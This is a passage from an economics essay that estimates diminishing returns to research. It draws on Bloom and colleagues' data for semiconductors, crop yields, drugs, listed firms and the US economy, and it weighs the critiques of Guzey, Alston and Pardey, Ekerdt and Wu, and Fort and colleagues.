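The 347-fold increase in the Intel row is not the upper end of a range, because one company's research spending can grow without research becoming harder. In 1971, Intel accounted for just 0.4% of Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the industry's research spending, and other companies were doing nearly all of the research that moved Moore's law forward. Intel's spending then grew enormously as it went from a start-up to the largest chipmaker, even after Bloom and colleagues reduced the figure in line with the company's falling share of semiconductor patents. Adding AMD, Intel's long-time competitor, hardly changes the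 result (352-fold), presumably for the same reason.

A milder version of this error could affect the industry totals. If the records miss early 1970s research by companies that later disappeared, research effort will seem to have grown faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including firms like Fairchild and National Semiconductor, but they acknowledge that some of the error may remain. Any remaining error of this kind would make their β too high, so the true φ would be above 0.8.

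### Measuring productivity instead of transistors

As a check, Bloom and colleagues replace the transistor count with TFP in the American semiconductor and related devices industry from 1975 to 2011. Unlike a transistor count, TFP reflects what chips cost to make.

On this measure, research productivity falls by 5.6% a year in the published paper, which uses the usual wage series, and by 4.6% and 4.4% a year with the two alternative series in its online appendix. Both alternatives give a β of 0.3, after rounding. These rounded values imply that the industry's TFP grew by somewhere between 13% and 18% a year, so β with the usual wage series must be between about 0.3 and 0.4.

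As with transistors, the result depends on which research counts. Whether to include research by the companies that make machines for chip factories depends on how much of a machine's value they charge for. If an equipment maker invents a better machine and charges chipmakers its full value, the chipmakers' capital costs rise along with their output, so their TFP stays the same and the equipment maker's research should be left out. If the machine is worth more than it costs, some of the benefit appears in the chipmakers' TFP, and the research should be included.

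Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity falls by between 3.2% a year (narrow spending, excluding equipment makers) and 6.1% a year (broad spending, including equipment makers). At the implied rates of TFP growth, β is between about 0.2 and 0.5 across all versions, and φ is at least 0.5.

This is probably the better estimate for comparing chips with the whole economy, because it measures both in TFP. It gives chips a β of 0.3 or 0.4 instead of the usual 0.2, which is still far below the economy's β of about 3. The main weakness is that semiconductor TFP depends on how statisticians adjust chip prices for quality. If they underestimate how much better chips have become, true TFP growth is higher than measured and β is lower.

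### The critics

Most published criticism of the semiconductor case concerns whether research productivity fell as much as Bloom and colleagues think. The blog essay *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation*, for example, accepts that a decline is plausible but calls their way of measuring it very crude. Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could remove the decline altogether.

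They start with the narrow measure, which reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Then they suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research in 2014 was for products such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next they suppose that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, as the most talented people moved into software, and that each researcher now has a quarter as many ideas as a result. The effective number of researchers would then be the same as in 1971. Finally, they suppose that the big chip companies have become old and bureaucratic, so that every improvement takes twice as many people, which would mean that ideas for chips have become twice as easy to find.

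The step about talent affects the result most and seems the weakest. It relies on a study of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top quarter of a percent were about six times as likely to earn a patent as those near the bottom of the top percent. Guzey and colleagues use the odds of ever having a patent to measure how many ideas a person produces, which is a large assumption. Dividing spending by wages also already corrects for some of the decline in talent, though perhaps not all.

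They don't believe the result themselves. They call it a hypothetical exercise and think it "extremely unlikely" that the research needed per doubling stayed constant. In a reply included in their essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law worldwide was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

All four assumptions make φ higher. If effort rose 4-fold, β is about 0.09, and if it did not rise, β is zero. Under the last assumption, β is slightly negative, so φ is just above 1 and chips would meet even the demanding test of rising research productivity. φ would also be higher if companies have become worse at research, because if bureaucracy explains part of the decline, less of it comes from the exhaustion of easy discoveries. Someone who accepts the whole critique can therefore be more confident than Bloom and colleagues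 that existing chip technology helps with the next advance.

A positive φ would be in doubt only if research effort grew faster than estimated, or if much of the progress came from outside the chip industry.

One possibility is that the data miss some research. Company accounts leave out research by governments and universities, and the sample covers only some suppliers of materials and design software. SIA's *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a report from the American chip industry's trade association, puts federal investment in semiconductor-specific research at $1.7 billion, with another $4.3 billion for related fields. Omitting such research biases β only if it grew at a different rate from company spending. If the missing research had risen from nothing in 1971 to equal all company research in 2014, total research effort would have risen 36-fold and β would be about 0.24.

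Wages could also make the estimate wrong. Bloom and colleagues divide the spending of companies from all over the world by American wages, but the same budget hires more people in countries where engineers are paid less. If companies moved research to such countries over the period, effort grew faster than estimated. The possible error is again small compared with the growth in transistor counts. If the industry's 2014 budget actually hired three times the estimated number of researchers, with no difference in quality, β would be about 0.27.

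### Do better computers flatter the estimate?

Chip designers depend on computers built from earlier chips, because a modern chip has far too many transistors to lay out by hand. The estimate of φ includes this effect.

Whether that is a flaw depends on where the help comes from. φ is supposed to capture help from faster chips, because that is the existing technology making its own next advance easier, but not help from better design algorithms or from physics that would have progressed anyway. For chips, the two kinds of help are hard to separate, since most design software would be useless on the computers of 1971.

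A rough calculation shows how much of φ could depend on computers. Suppose computers supply a fifth of the input to chip research, the top of the range that Besiroglu and colleagues found for equipment in most American research fields. Suppose also that the computing power a research budget buys, relative to the labor it buys, grows by 35% a year. Cheaper computing then adds about 7 percentage points a year to the growth of effective research input, which is missed when research spending is divided by wages. Effective input grows by 13.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and β is 0.39 instead of 0.19.

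On these assumptions, φ is about 0.8 with the help of computers and 0.6 without it. φ without computers would be as low as zero only if computers supplied about four fifths of the input to chip research. That share seems too high for 1971 to 2014, when companies were employing many more engineers every year. It could become realistic if software took over most design work, but then computers would largely be replacing the researchers, and φ without computers would be less relevant.

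### Since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' figures end in 2014. People were already saying then that Moore's law was slowing down, although Bloom and colleagues remark that "there always seems to be such discussion". The blog essay *Eroom's law strikes again* describes a slowdown in the growth of computing power and argues that falling research productivity must explain much of it. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards.) The research effort needed for each doubling has been rising exponentially, and no industry can sustain exponential growth in research effort forever.

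Slower growth doesn't by itself mean that φ has changed. If research effort had stopped growing in 2014 and β had stayed at the old estimate of 0.2, growth in transistor counts would have fallen from 35% a year to about 19% by 2026, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to more than three and a half. A slowdown of that size would be evidence of a higher β only if research effort had kept growing.

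The next table takes the change in the growth rate into account for hypothetical cases where the growth of transistor counts declines smoothly from 35% a year in 2014 to a lower rate in 2026. λ is 1 throughout.

| Growth of transistor counts in 2026 | φ for 2014–2026 if effort grew 6.8% a year | Growth of effort at which φ would be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.8 | 35% a year |
| 25% | 0.7 | 27% a year |
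| 20% | 0.6 | 22% a year |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10% a year |

If effort has kept growing at its historical rate, φ is positive in every case, but only barely if growth has fallen to 10%. In the 20% case, effort would need to have risen about 14-fold in twelve years to make φ negative. In the 10% case, a threefold rise would be enough. A moderate slowdown therefore leaves φ positive, but a severe one combined with a surge in research spending could make it negative.

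Transistor counts may also be a worse measure of progress than they used to be. Bloom and colleagues noted that the industry had shifted its priorities from speed toward saving energy, and a transistor count doesn't measure energy use. It also doesn't measure cost. A chip with twice as many transistors that costs twice as much to make counts as a full doubling under Moore's law, although a buyer gets no more transistors per dollar. If the cost of chip factories has been rising faster than the output of each factory, progress measured by cost has slowed more than progress measured by transistors, and φ on that measure is lower.

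## What do crops, medicines and ordinary firms show?

Chips may be an unusual case, so Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to crops, medical research and publicly traded companies. Their 2020 article keeps the 2017 working paper's main figures for these fields and adds estimates for farm productivity and a wider sample of manufacturers. β is larger in nearly every case than it is for chips, but φ ranges from far below zero to well above it.

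### Crop yields

Bloom and colleagues measured technology for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the harvest per acre planted on American farms from 1969 to 2009. They smoothed the yields to remove the effects of weather, then compared public and private research spending on each crop with yield growth over the next five years. Their narrow measure of research spending covers only breeding and genetic engineering, while the broad measure also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides.

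| Crop | Research counted | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity per year | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Narrow | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn | Broad | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Soybeans | Narrow | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 |
| Soybeans | Broad | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 | −2.8 |
| Cotton | Narrow | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton | Broad | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
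| Wheat | Narrow | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 |
| Wheat | Broad | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | −2.7 |

Seven of the eight estimates of φ are well below zero. For corn, the number of bushels per acre that each researcher added in a year fell about 7-fold on the broad count and 30-fold on the narrow one. In chips, the absolute gain per researcher rose 64,000-fold. Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues treat crop yields as exponential, when the yields of all four crops grew in a straight line. Straight-line growth would explain why percentage growth slowed, but φ would still be below zero, because each researcher adds less if yields rise by the same amount every year while the number of researchers grows.

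Cotton is the exception on the broad count. Its research productivity rose, so it passes even test (a), which chips fail. But this result depends heavily on the first and last years. The figures imply that the growth rate of yields nearly tripled over the period, while research effort rose by only 70%. If yields had risen by the same total amount in a straight line, φ would have been about −1 instead of 1.9. φ is also negative if pesticide research is excluded. Cotton is therefore weak evidence that knowledge helps cotton research more than it helps chip research, though it shows that research productivity can rise in a field for decades.

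Yields may be the wrong measure of crop research. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* points out that a pest-resistant crop can save a farmer money on pesticides without raising the yield much, and that drought resistance has no visible effect in a wet year. If more research now has such aims, the effort behind yields has grown less than the table suggests. But the share of corn research aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83% to 95% for that research to have stayed equally productive. Raising φ for corn to zero would take a similar fall, of 86% to 97%, because growth in corn yields also slowed.

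Farmers may also have moved onto worse land, which would have hidden the progress in seeds. Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops shrank, that land quality would have had to fall implausibly fast, and that they get similar results within individual states.

### Farm productivity as a whole

Yields per acre also leave out any savings in labor or machinery. The 2020 article therefore includes TFP for all of American agriculture and compares it with American farm research (1970–2007) and with farm research worldwide (1980–2010).

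In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 1.6 using American research and 2.7 using global research, assuming that researchers' wages grew one percentage point a year faster than graduate earnings. With the usual wage series, which is graduate earnings itself, research productivity falls one point a year faster, so β is about 2.2 and 3.3, and φ is about −1.2 and −2.3.

Farm TFP is a better comparison with chips than crop yields are, because the semiconductor β of 0.3 or 0.4 is also based on TFP. By this measure, farming has much stronger diminishing returns than chipmaking and roughly the same as the whole economy. It isn't clear whether the count of farm research should include foreign work. American farmers can use foreign discoveries, but a wheat variety bred for India may be of little use in Kansas.

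### Alston and Pardey's objection

The most detailed criticism of the farm evidence comes from two agricultural economists, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* They accept that productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen. Their own figures for the American economy show a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005, close to the result they dispute. But they reject calling this a fall in the productivity of researchers, because that follows only if an "idea" is whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage. They would have "much less quarrel" with a paper that asked only whether exponential growth was getting harder.

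This objection has less force against test (b), which compares absolute gains, and the crops mostly fail that too.

Alston and Pardey also argue that research takes decades to reach farms and then goes out of date. One standard model spreads the effects of farm research over 35 years and another over 50. In both, the effects build up slowly and then fade to nothing, as pests evolve and better varieties replace old ones. Bloom and colleagues, by contrast, compare research with growth over the next five years and treat the effects of research as permanent.

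The delay probably makes some of the crop estimates too high. *Research Productivity and Output Growth in US Agriculture* (Fuglie and colleagues, 2017) reports that government spending on farm research slowed after about 1980, while business spending rose sharply, especially on seeds and biotechnology. If new seeds take decades to have their full effect, much of the 23-fold rise in corn and soybean research could not have shown up in yields by 2009. The narrow counts are the most prone to this error.

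But the alternative model doesn't remove diminishing returns. In the version that Alston and Pardey describe,

productivity = constant × K^b

where K is a stock of usable knowledge, built up from past research. If research took effect at once and never went out of date, K would grow each year by that year's research. The equation would then be the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − 1/b. φ would be positive only if b were above 1, meaning that 1% more knowledge raised productivity by more than 1%. With delays and obsolescence, steady growth in research still makes K grow at the same rate in the long run, and productivity grows b times as fast, so b plays the part of r.

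If the research workforce stays the same size, the model predicts an even worse outcome than the idea production function does. All research eventually goes into replacing outdated knowledge, and productivity stops growing. The paper calls research productivity constant here because each dollar adds as much to the stock of knowledge as before.

Their evidence on wheat can test the sign of φ. They find that American farmers adopted about 8 new varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of scientists breeding wheat stayed at around 200 from 1970 onward, so breeders have clearly become better at producing varieties. But wheat yields grew no faster than linearly over the same decades, so the average new variety seems to add much less to yields than before. Some varieties are useful only because they keep yields from falling as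 pests adapt, and that benefit doesn't appear as yield growth.

The flat number of breeders matters more for φ. If a constant number of scientists adds a constant number of bushels per acre each year, φ is zero. In Bloom and colleagues' smoothed data, wheat yield growth slowed somewhat more than this implies, so φ would be about −0.8. Both values are far above the −5.8 in the table, which is based on a 6-fold rise in spending on wheat seeds. The spending figures are partly guesswork, because Bloom and colleagues had to use surveys from a handful of years to estimate how companies and governments divided their budgets among crops.

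However, Alston and Pardey think that counting current scientists is a poor measure too, since today's varieties come from past research. They prefer the knowledge stock, which they estimate rose from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017, or 3.3% a year. Yields rose by roughly 0.9% a year. If the stock explains all of that growth, b is about 0.27 and φ is about −2.7. That matches the table's broad count, whereas counting current scientists puts φ near zero. So their preferred measure provides no evidence of positive feedback in wheat.

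They also cite a 492-study review that found the financial return on farm research to be as high as ever. This is compatible with a negative φ, because a 1% gain in productivity is worth more money when farm output is larger.

### New drugs, cancer and heart disease

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues first count the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year. Between 1970 and 2014, drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold, but the number of approvals showed little trend. Approvals per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat, so the overall fall was 5-fold, or 3.5% a year. This measure counts every drug equally, although only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes.

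They then measure progress against a disease in years of life saved, which they calculate from its share of all deaths, the years of life a victim loses and the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure research effort by counting publications about the disease in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and separately by counting only those on clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Change per year, per publication | Change per year, per trial publication |
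|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8% | −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | −7.2% |

Bloom and colleagues give no β for any of the medical cases, because its value would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. For heart disease, for example, life expectancy could serve as the level of technology. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 11% over the period, so a 5-fold fall in research productivity would mean a φ of about −16. Remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose by about 26%, which would make φ about −7.

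The sign of φ is easier to interpret than its size. Output here is an absolute gain, so if λ is 1, falling research productivity means that φ is negative for the chosen measure. This conclusion is fragile for all cancers combined, because with λ at 0.75, research productivity per publication rises by 0.4% a year instead of falling. Guzey and colleagues also show that a fall in medical research productivity would become a rise if life expectancy were treated as the logarithm of the number of ideas.

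Research on cancer, and on breast cancer in particular, became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward, a reversal that a single trend would hide. In 1985, each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, in some areas, ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. In the idea production function, φ would then change from positive to negative as such a field matured, instead of staying constant.

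Screening could also explain the early rise. The cancer figures use the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis, and screening raises that share by finding cancers earlier, even if patients die at the same age as before. The later fall could also reflect the use of publications to measure research, since their number may have grown faster than the research behind them.

### Listed companies

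Case studies could be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also examined American listed companies from 1980 to 2015. Because they had no direct measure of each company's technology, they used growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. The table covers companies they could follow across three decades.

| Measure of output | Companies | Fall in research productivity per year | β | φ |
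|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 469 | 11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Market value | 335 | 9.2% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Employment | 319 | 14.5% | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Sales per worker | 337 | 4.5% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

With the alternative wage series, β is as low as 0.8. On most measures, research productivity therefore fell faster in companies than in chips, while φ stayed near or moderately below zero.

These companies are not typical, because Bloom and colleagues started with 15,128 that reported research spending and kept only those with at least three years of data in each decade. They also left out any decade in which a company's output shrank, because research productivity cannot be negative in their framework. When they used a looser rule, replacing every growth rate below 1% with 1%, the sales sample grew to 986 companies and research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year.

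The effect on β could be larger. The figures in the table imply that sales at the selected companies grew by about 10% a year, much faster than the economy. Growth is the denominator of β, so selecting fast-growing companies lowers β. If average growth had been 5% and research productivity had fallen just as fast, β would have been 2.2 and φ would have been −1.2.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Research effort at these companies grew by 6.7% a year, so the rest of the 11.1% fall came from slower sales growth. Successful companies' sales growth tends to slow as they fill their markets, regardless of their research. If that fully explained the slowdown, β would be about 0.7 and φ about 0.3.

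The comparison with the economy's φ of −2.1 also depends on whether companies' growth is measured in sales or productivity. A company that becomes 1% more productive can cut its prices and may increase its sales by much more than 1%. If its sales rise by 3%, a β of 1.1 for sales is equivalent to 3.3 for productivity, which puts φ at −2.3. Companies could therefore have the same diminishing returns as the economy even though their φ looks much higher when measured by sales. Sales can also grow because a company takes customers from a rival, which adds nothing to technology overall.

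Companies differ widely around the average. Research productivity rose at 22% of those that Bloom and colleagues followed for two decades and at 12% of those they followed for three. In the Census data they added for the 2020 article, which cover about 1,300 manufacturers, including private ones, it also fell on average, by 7.8% a year, or 6.0% when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages.

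### Other countries and recent years

*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeats the company study for Germany and China. The German data come from an official innovation survey (1992–2017) in which half the firms have 31 employees or fewer. The Chinese data cover listed firms from 2001 to 2019. The paper applies the same selection rules in both countries and compares two consecutive decades.

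| Measure of output | Germany, change per year | China, change per year | United States, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −7.8% | −27.3% | −13.6% |
| Employment | −7.0% | −15.4% | −10.3% |
| Sales per worker | −2.4% | −23.1% | −7.9% |

The American column gives Bloom and colleagues' figures for companies over two decades. The decline is much slower among German firms than among American firms. Boeing and Hünermund call the German and American declines remarkably similar, but they compare German firms with the American economy as a whole.

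The Chinese figures come from a period when research effort at these firms grew by more than 20% a year. Firms were moving from copying foreign technology to doing their own research, so a steep fall was likely even if research hadn't become harder. In the last decade of the data, the decline slowed to 7.3% a year.

Boeing and Hünermund don't report β. Their results show that firms in both countries fail test (a), but φ could still be positive wherever output grew faster than research productivity fell. For sales, that would take average growth above 7.8% a year in Germany and above 27.3% in China.

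Results for industries are less uniform. What's New Under the Sun describes a study by Miyagawa and Ishikawa of TFP growth per researcher between 1996 and 2015. Growth per researcher fell in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Within Japanese manufacturing, it rose in some industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. In German information services, it was higher in the second decade than in the first.

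More recent figures for American manufacturing are worse, but they are hard to convert into a φ. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, find that TFP growth fell to near zero between 2010 and 2022, and that the slowdown was broad. Unless research effort fell just as sharply, research productivity must have collapsed. But in the idea production function, diminishing returns slow progress only as the level of technology rises, and here it barely rose. Much of the sudden slowdown is therefore probably due to something else, or to an error in measuring TFP.

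## Are returns negative for the economy and for science as a whole?

The usual estimate for the American economy uses the same method as the estimates for chips and crops. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The fall is larger than the rise in effort by a factor of slightly less than 2, because TFP growth also slowed. These figures underlie the published β of about 3.1, and so the φ of about −2.1. At that rate the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

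The 41-fold fall is in percentage growth per effective researcher. These figures imply that TFP rose about 3.3-fold over the period, so the absolute gain per effective researcher still fell about 12-fold.

Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but much of that fall happened before the 1980s. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell only 1.7-fold, and it rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered. If TFP grew by about 1.5% a year after the 1980s, φ for those decades would be roughly −0.7.

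Other economists have used a wide range of values. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) lists −1.63 from one earlier paper and −2.03, −4 and −19 from another. It also cites an estimate of +0.88, which Michael Peters obtained from the settlement of expelled people in Germany after the Second World War. His estimate is based on differences between places, and a town can become more productive by adopting ideas from elsewhere, so the estimate may not apply to the discovery of new ideas.

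The American figure measures TFP growth per unit of research spending, not scientific discovery. A discovery about distant galaxies may never affect productivity, and a retailer can raise TFP by reorganizing its warehouses. Much of the spending also goes to product development rather than science.

### Direct measures of science

In 2018 Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and pick the more important one. Physicists tended to choose discoveries from the early twentieth century over later ones, while scientists in chemistry and medicine slightly favored later discoveries. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing major breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, even though the number of scientists had increased enormously.

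If that is right, and if knowledge is a count of equally important discoveries, φ for science is negative. This holds however much researchers duplicate each other's work, because as long as extra scientists contribute anything (λ above zero), the yearly number of discoveries can stay flat only if existing knowledge makes the next one harder. But the Nobel committees award at most one prize per field each year, so the survey covers only the best discoveries and could miss a large increase in the number of good ones. Scientists may also underrate recent work whose importance isn't clear yet.

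Researchers have also used citations to study whether papers open new directions. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored millions of papers and patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed most of this decline to papers recorded with no references, which get the maximum score. They said that such records are more common among old papers and that many are database errors. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they correct for these records.

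Whoever is right, the score is weak evidence about φ. A paper that builds closely on earlier work gets a low score, but it is also an example of existing knowledge helping the next discovery. So a field could become less disruptive on this measure while its φ was well above zero.

Counts of papers and citations per researcher are also hard to interpret. When teams grow, each scientist can appear on more papers even if the total number of papers stays the same. When the number of papers grows, the total number of citations grows too.

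In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones documented a rise in team size and in inventors' age at first patent. This rise is better evidence that research has become more demanding, but it doesn't give a value for φ, because researchers who train longer might make larger discoveries. Teams might also have grown partly because working together has become easier.

Some evidence therefore suggests that discovery has become harder, but no measure of scientific knowledge is good enough to give a reliable φ, and the estimate of −2.1 can't be used as a substitute.

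### Is TFP a measure of innovation?

Guzey and colleagues think TFP should never be used to measure innovation, because it can fall for years while technology improves. They point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while crop yields rose by 16%, life expectancy rose by 2.6 years and chips improved enormously. Other countries have had longer declines. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real GDP per person had doubled, and the United Kingdom's was lower in 2019 than in 2003.

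They also argue that economic statistics miss much of the value of free products. Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias that people used to pay for, so GDP may have fallen slightly even though far more people now have an encyclopedia.

The examples show that TFP can be a poor guide to technology in a single decade or country. They are weaker evidence about the American trend over 80 years, because recessions matter much less over such a long period. Guzey and colleagues say they "really don't know" whether ideas are getting harder to find.

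If λ = 1 and growth is steady, φ can be as high as zero only if American technology improved 23-fold, as much as research effort rose. Measured TFP rose 3.3-fold, so a further sevenfold improvement would have to be missing from the statistics. To judge how much is missing, Guzey and colleagues ask whether a reader earning $200,000 a year would rather keep the salary and give up the internet, or keep the internet and earn $100,000. For someone who finds the choice difficult, the internet is worth about as much as a doubling of income. If that were true of everyone, and all of the benefit had arrived in the last 30 years of the data, φ would rise to about −0.4.

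TFP growth can also overstate innovation. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites a finding that about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers moving to firms with high profit margins. Removing that part would lower measured technological growth and make φ even more negative.

As with crop yields, Guzey and colleagues object that American TFP has grown linearly since 1950, not exponentially. Linear growth would strengthen the case for a negative φ, because it implies that φ is negative for any λ above zero. With steady exponential growth, φ would be positive if λ were low enough.

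Bloom and colleagues similarly argue in their reply that if exponential growth in research produces only linear growth in productivity, exponential productivity growth must be getting harder to achieve.

Neither side defends Romer's original assumption that research productivity is constant. Guzey and colleagues quote a 2018 interview in which Romer said that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns. Romer thought the cause could be fishing out or the difficulty of expanding research quickly.

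### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Ekerdt and Wu accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers doing research rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, the newcomers were less able on average.

Dividing research spending by average pay doesn't fully correct for a fall in researchers' average ability. The right wage to divide by is the pay for a fixed amount of ability. When average ability falls, average pay grows more slowly than that wage, so dividing by average pay gives something close to a count of researchers, regardless of their ability.

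Since nobody can observe research ability directly, Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers, based partly on what they could earn. They choose the spread of abilities that best reproduces two patterns:

- The spread of earnings among researchers and other graduates has widened since 1960, as it would if colleges had begun to admit people of more varied ability.
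- Researchers who leave research earn about 8% less beforehand than those who stay. People who are close to leaving are probably similar to those who only just chose to enter, so the newest researchers are probably below average.

The model implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the increase in the share of workers with a college education, from about 10% to 37%. The share of graduates who go into research declined, which slightly raised the average.

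Allowing for lower ability raises Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of φ from −0.72 to 0.07. They start from −0.72 rather than −2.1 because they count researchers since 1960 instead of measuring spending since the 1930s. The returns to research, r, rise from 0.58 to 1.08, so the model's long-run growth rate nearly doubles for a given rate of population growth.

Ekerdt and Wu call this source of diminishing returns "transitional" because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research stops rising. Ordinary crowding (λ below 1) continues as long as the number of researchers grows, even if their share stays the same.

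Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, extend the period to 2021 and estimate a slightly larger fall, of 52.6%. For evidence that doesn't rely on earnings, they also compare the test scores of two groups of young Americans, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Among those who became scientists or engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later group. Other workers' scores showed no such change.

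Ekerdt and Wu also compare inventors who received patents in the same year but began patenting in different decades. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They acknowledge that this might partly reflect the growing amount that new inventors have to learn, which would be a permanent source of diminishing returns. The comparison can't show whether patents as a whole have become better or worse, because it removes any change that affects all inventors in a given year.

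The estimated fall in ability depends heavily on the assumption that selection explains all of the widening in graduates' earnings. Pay could also have become more unequal because employers began to reward the same differences in ability more, in which case ability fell by less than 49%. To support their estimate, Ekerdt and Wu compare their model's prediction for graduate pay with an independent study. The study finds that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined, and the model predicts 32%.

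Even if the fall in ability is right, the positive φ depends on the growth rate used for the number of researchers. The calculation uses 2.6% a year, but Ekerdt and Wu also report that the number rose 6-fold between 1960 and 2017, which is 3.1% a year. With 3.1%, φ rises from about −1.1 to −0.3 and stays negative.

Their formula also assumes that TFP grew at a steady 1.5% a year. If TFP instead rose by a constant amount each year, φ would be negative as long as ability-adjusted research effort grew, which it did. If that growth in TFP averaged 1.5% a year, φ would be about −0.9. Lower ability therefore explains a good part of the measured decline, but probably not enough to make φ positive.

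The same correction can be applied to the longer series. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, compounded. If ability had been falling at that rate since the 1930s, subtracting it from the growth rate of research effort would raise the usual estimate from −2.1 to about −1.3.

### Does missing equipment explain the decline?

Growiec and colleagues blame a shortage of research equipment, which extra staff can't easily replace. Between 1968 and 2019, a given researcher's contribution grew about 1% a year, while the contribution of a given amount of equipment rose and fell with no clear trend. After allowing for both, they find no long-run fall in how many patent applications research yields.

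That result is about absolute output, so it suggests a φ of zero or above for patents. Counting equipment as well as researchers lowers φ, because equipment has grown faster than the number of researchers, so equipment isn't what makes φ positive. If equipment has a fifth of the weight, φ for patents falls from about 0.45 to about 0.35.

For TFP, the same adjustment would lower φ by about 0.2, so a shortage of equipment can't turn a negative φ positive.

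### Rising patents per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They use confidential Census records to follow all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, and match the firms to their patents. Like Bloom and colleagues, they find that research inputs rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat. But they look for the decline separately in two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth.

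Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, as did citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, so studies limited to manufacturing now miss most of them.

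Fort and colleagues also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it changes its research spending. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so a firm that doubled its research budget could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more by the end. These estimates compare each firm with itself over time, but they don't show that the spending caused the extra patents, because a firm may spend more on research when it already has promising ideas.

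The elasticity describes what happens when one firm spends more at a given time, so it is closer to λ than to φ. Rising patents per dollar are better evidence about φ, because they show that the absolute yield of research rose as the stock of patents grew. If each patent adds the same amount of knowledge, φ is positive.

Fort and colleagues find that firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. This link didn't weaken over four decades and was strongest in the later years, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting more trivial inventions. The part of growth that patents don't explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure as factors that can hold growth back. They also suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, which would make research part of the problem.

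These results don't necessarily contradict a negative φ for productivity, because patents can get easier to produce while a given gain in productivity gets harder. The steady link is between the percentage growth of a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker, and a firm with a larger stock of patents needs more new ones each year to achieve the same percentage growth. Suppose that 1% more patents raises productivity by b%. Growiec and colleagues' national figures imply a β for patents of about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the measure of research effort. β for productivity is that number divided by b, so φ for productivity is positive only if b is above about 0.5 to 0.7. If b is 0.3, φ is about +0.3 to +0.5 for patents and −0.7 to −1.3 for productivity.

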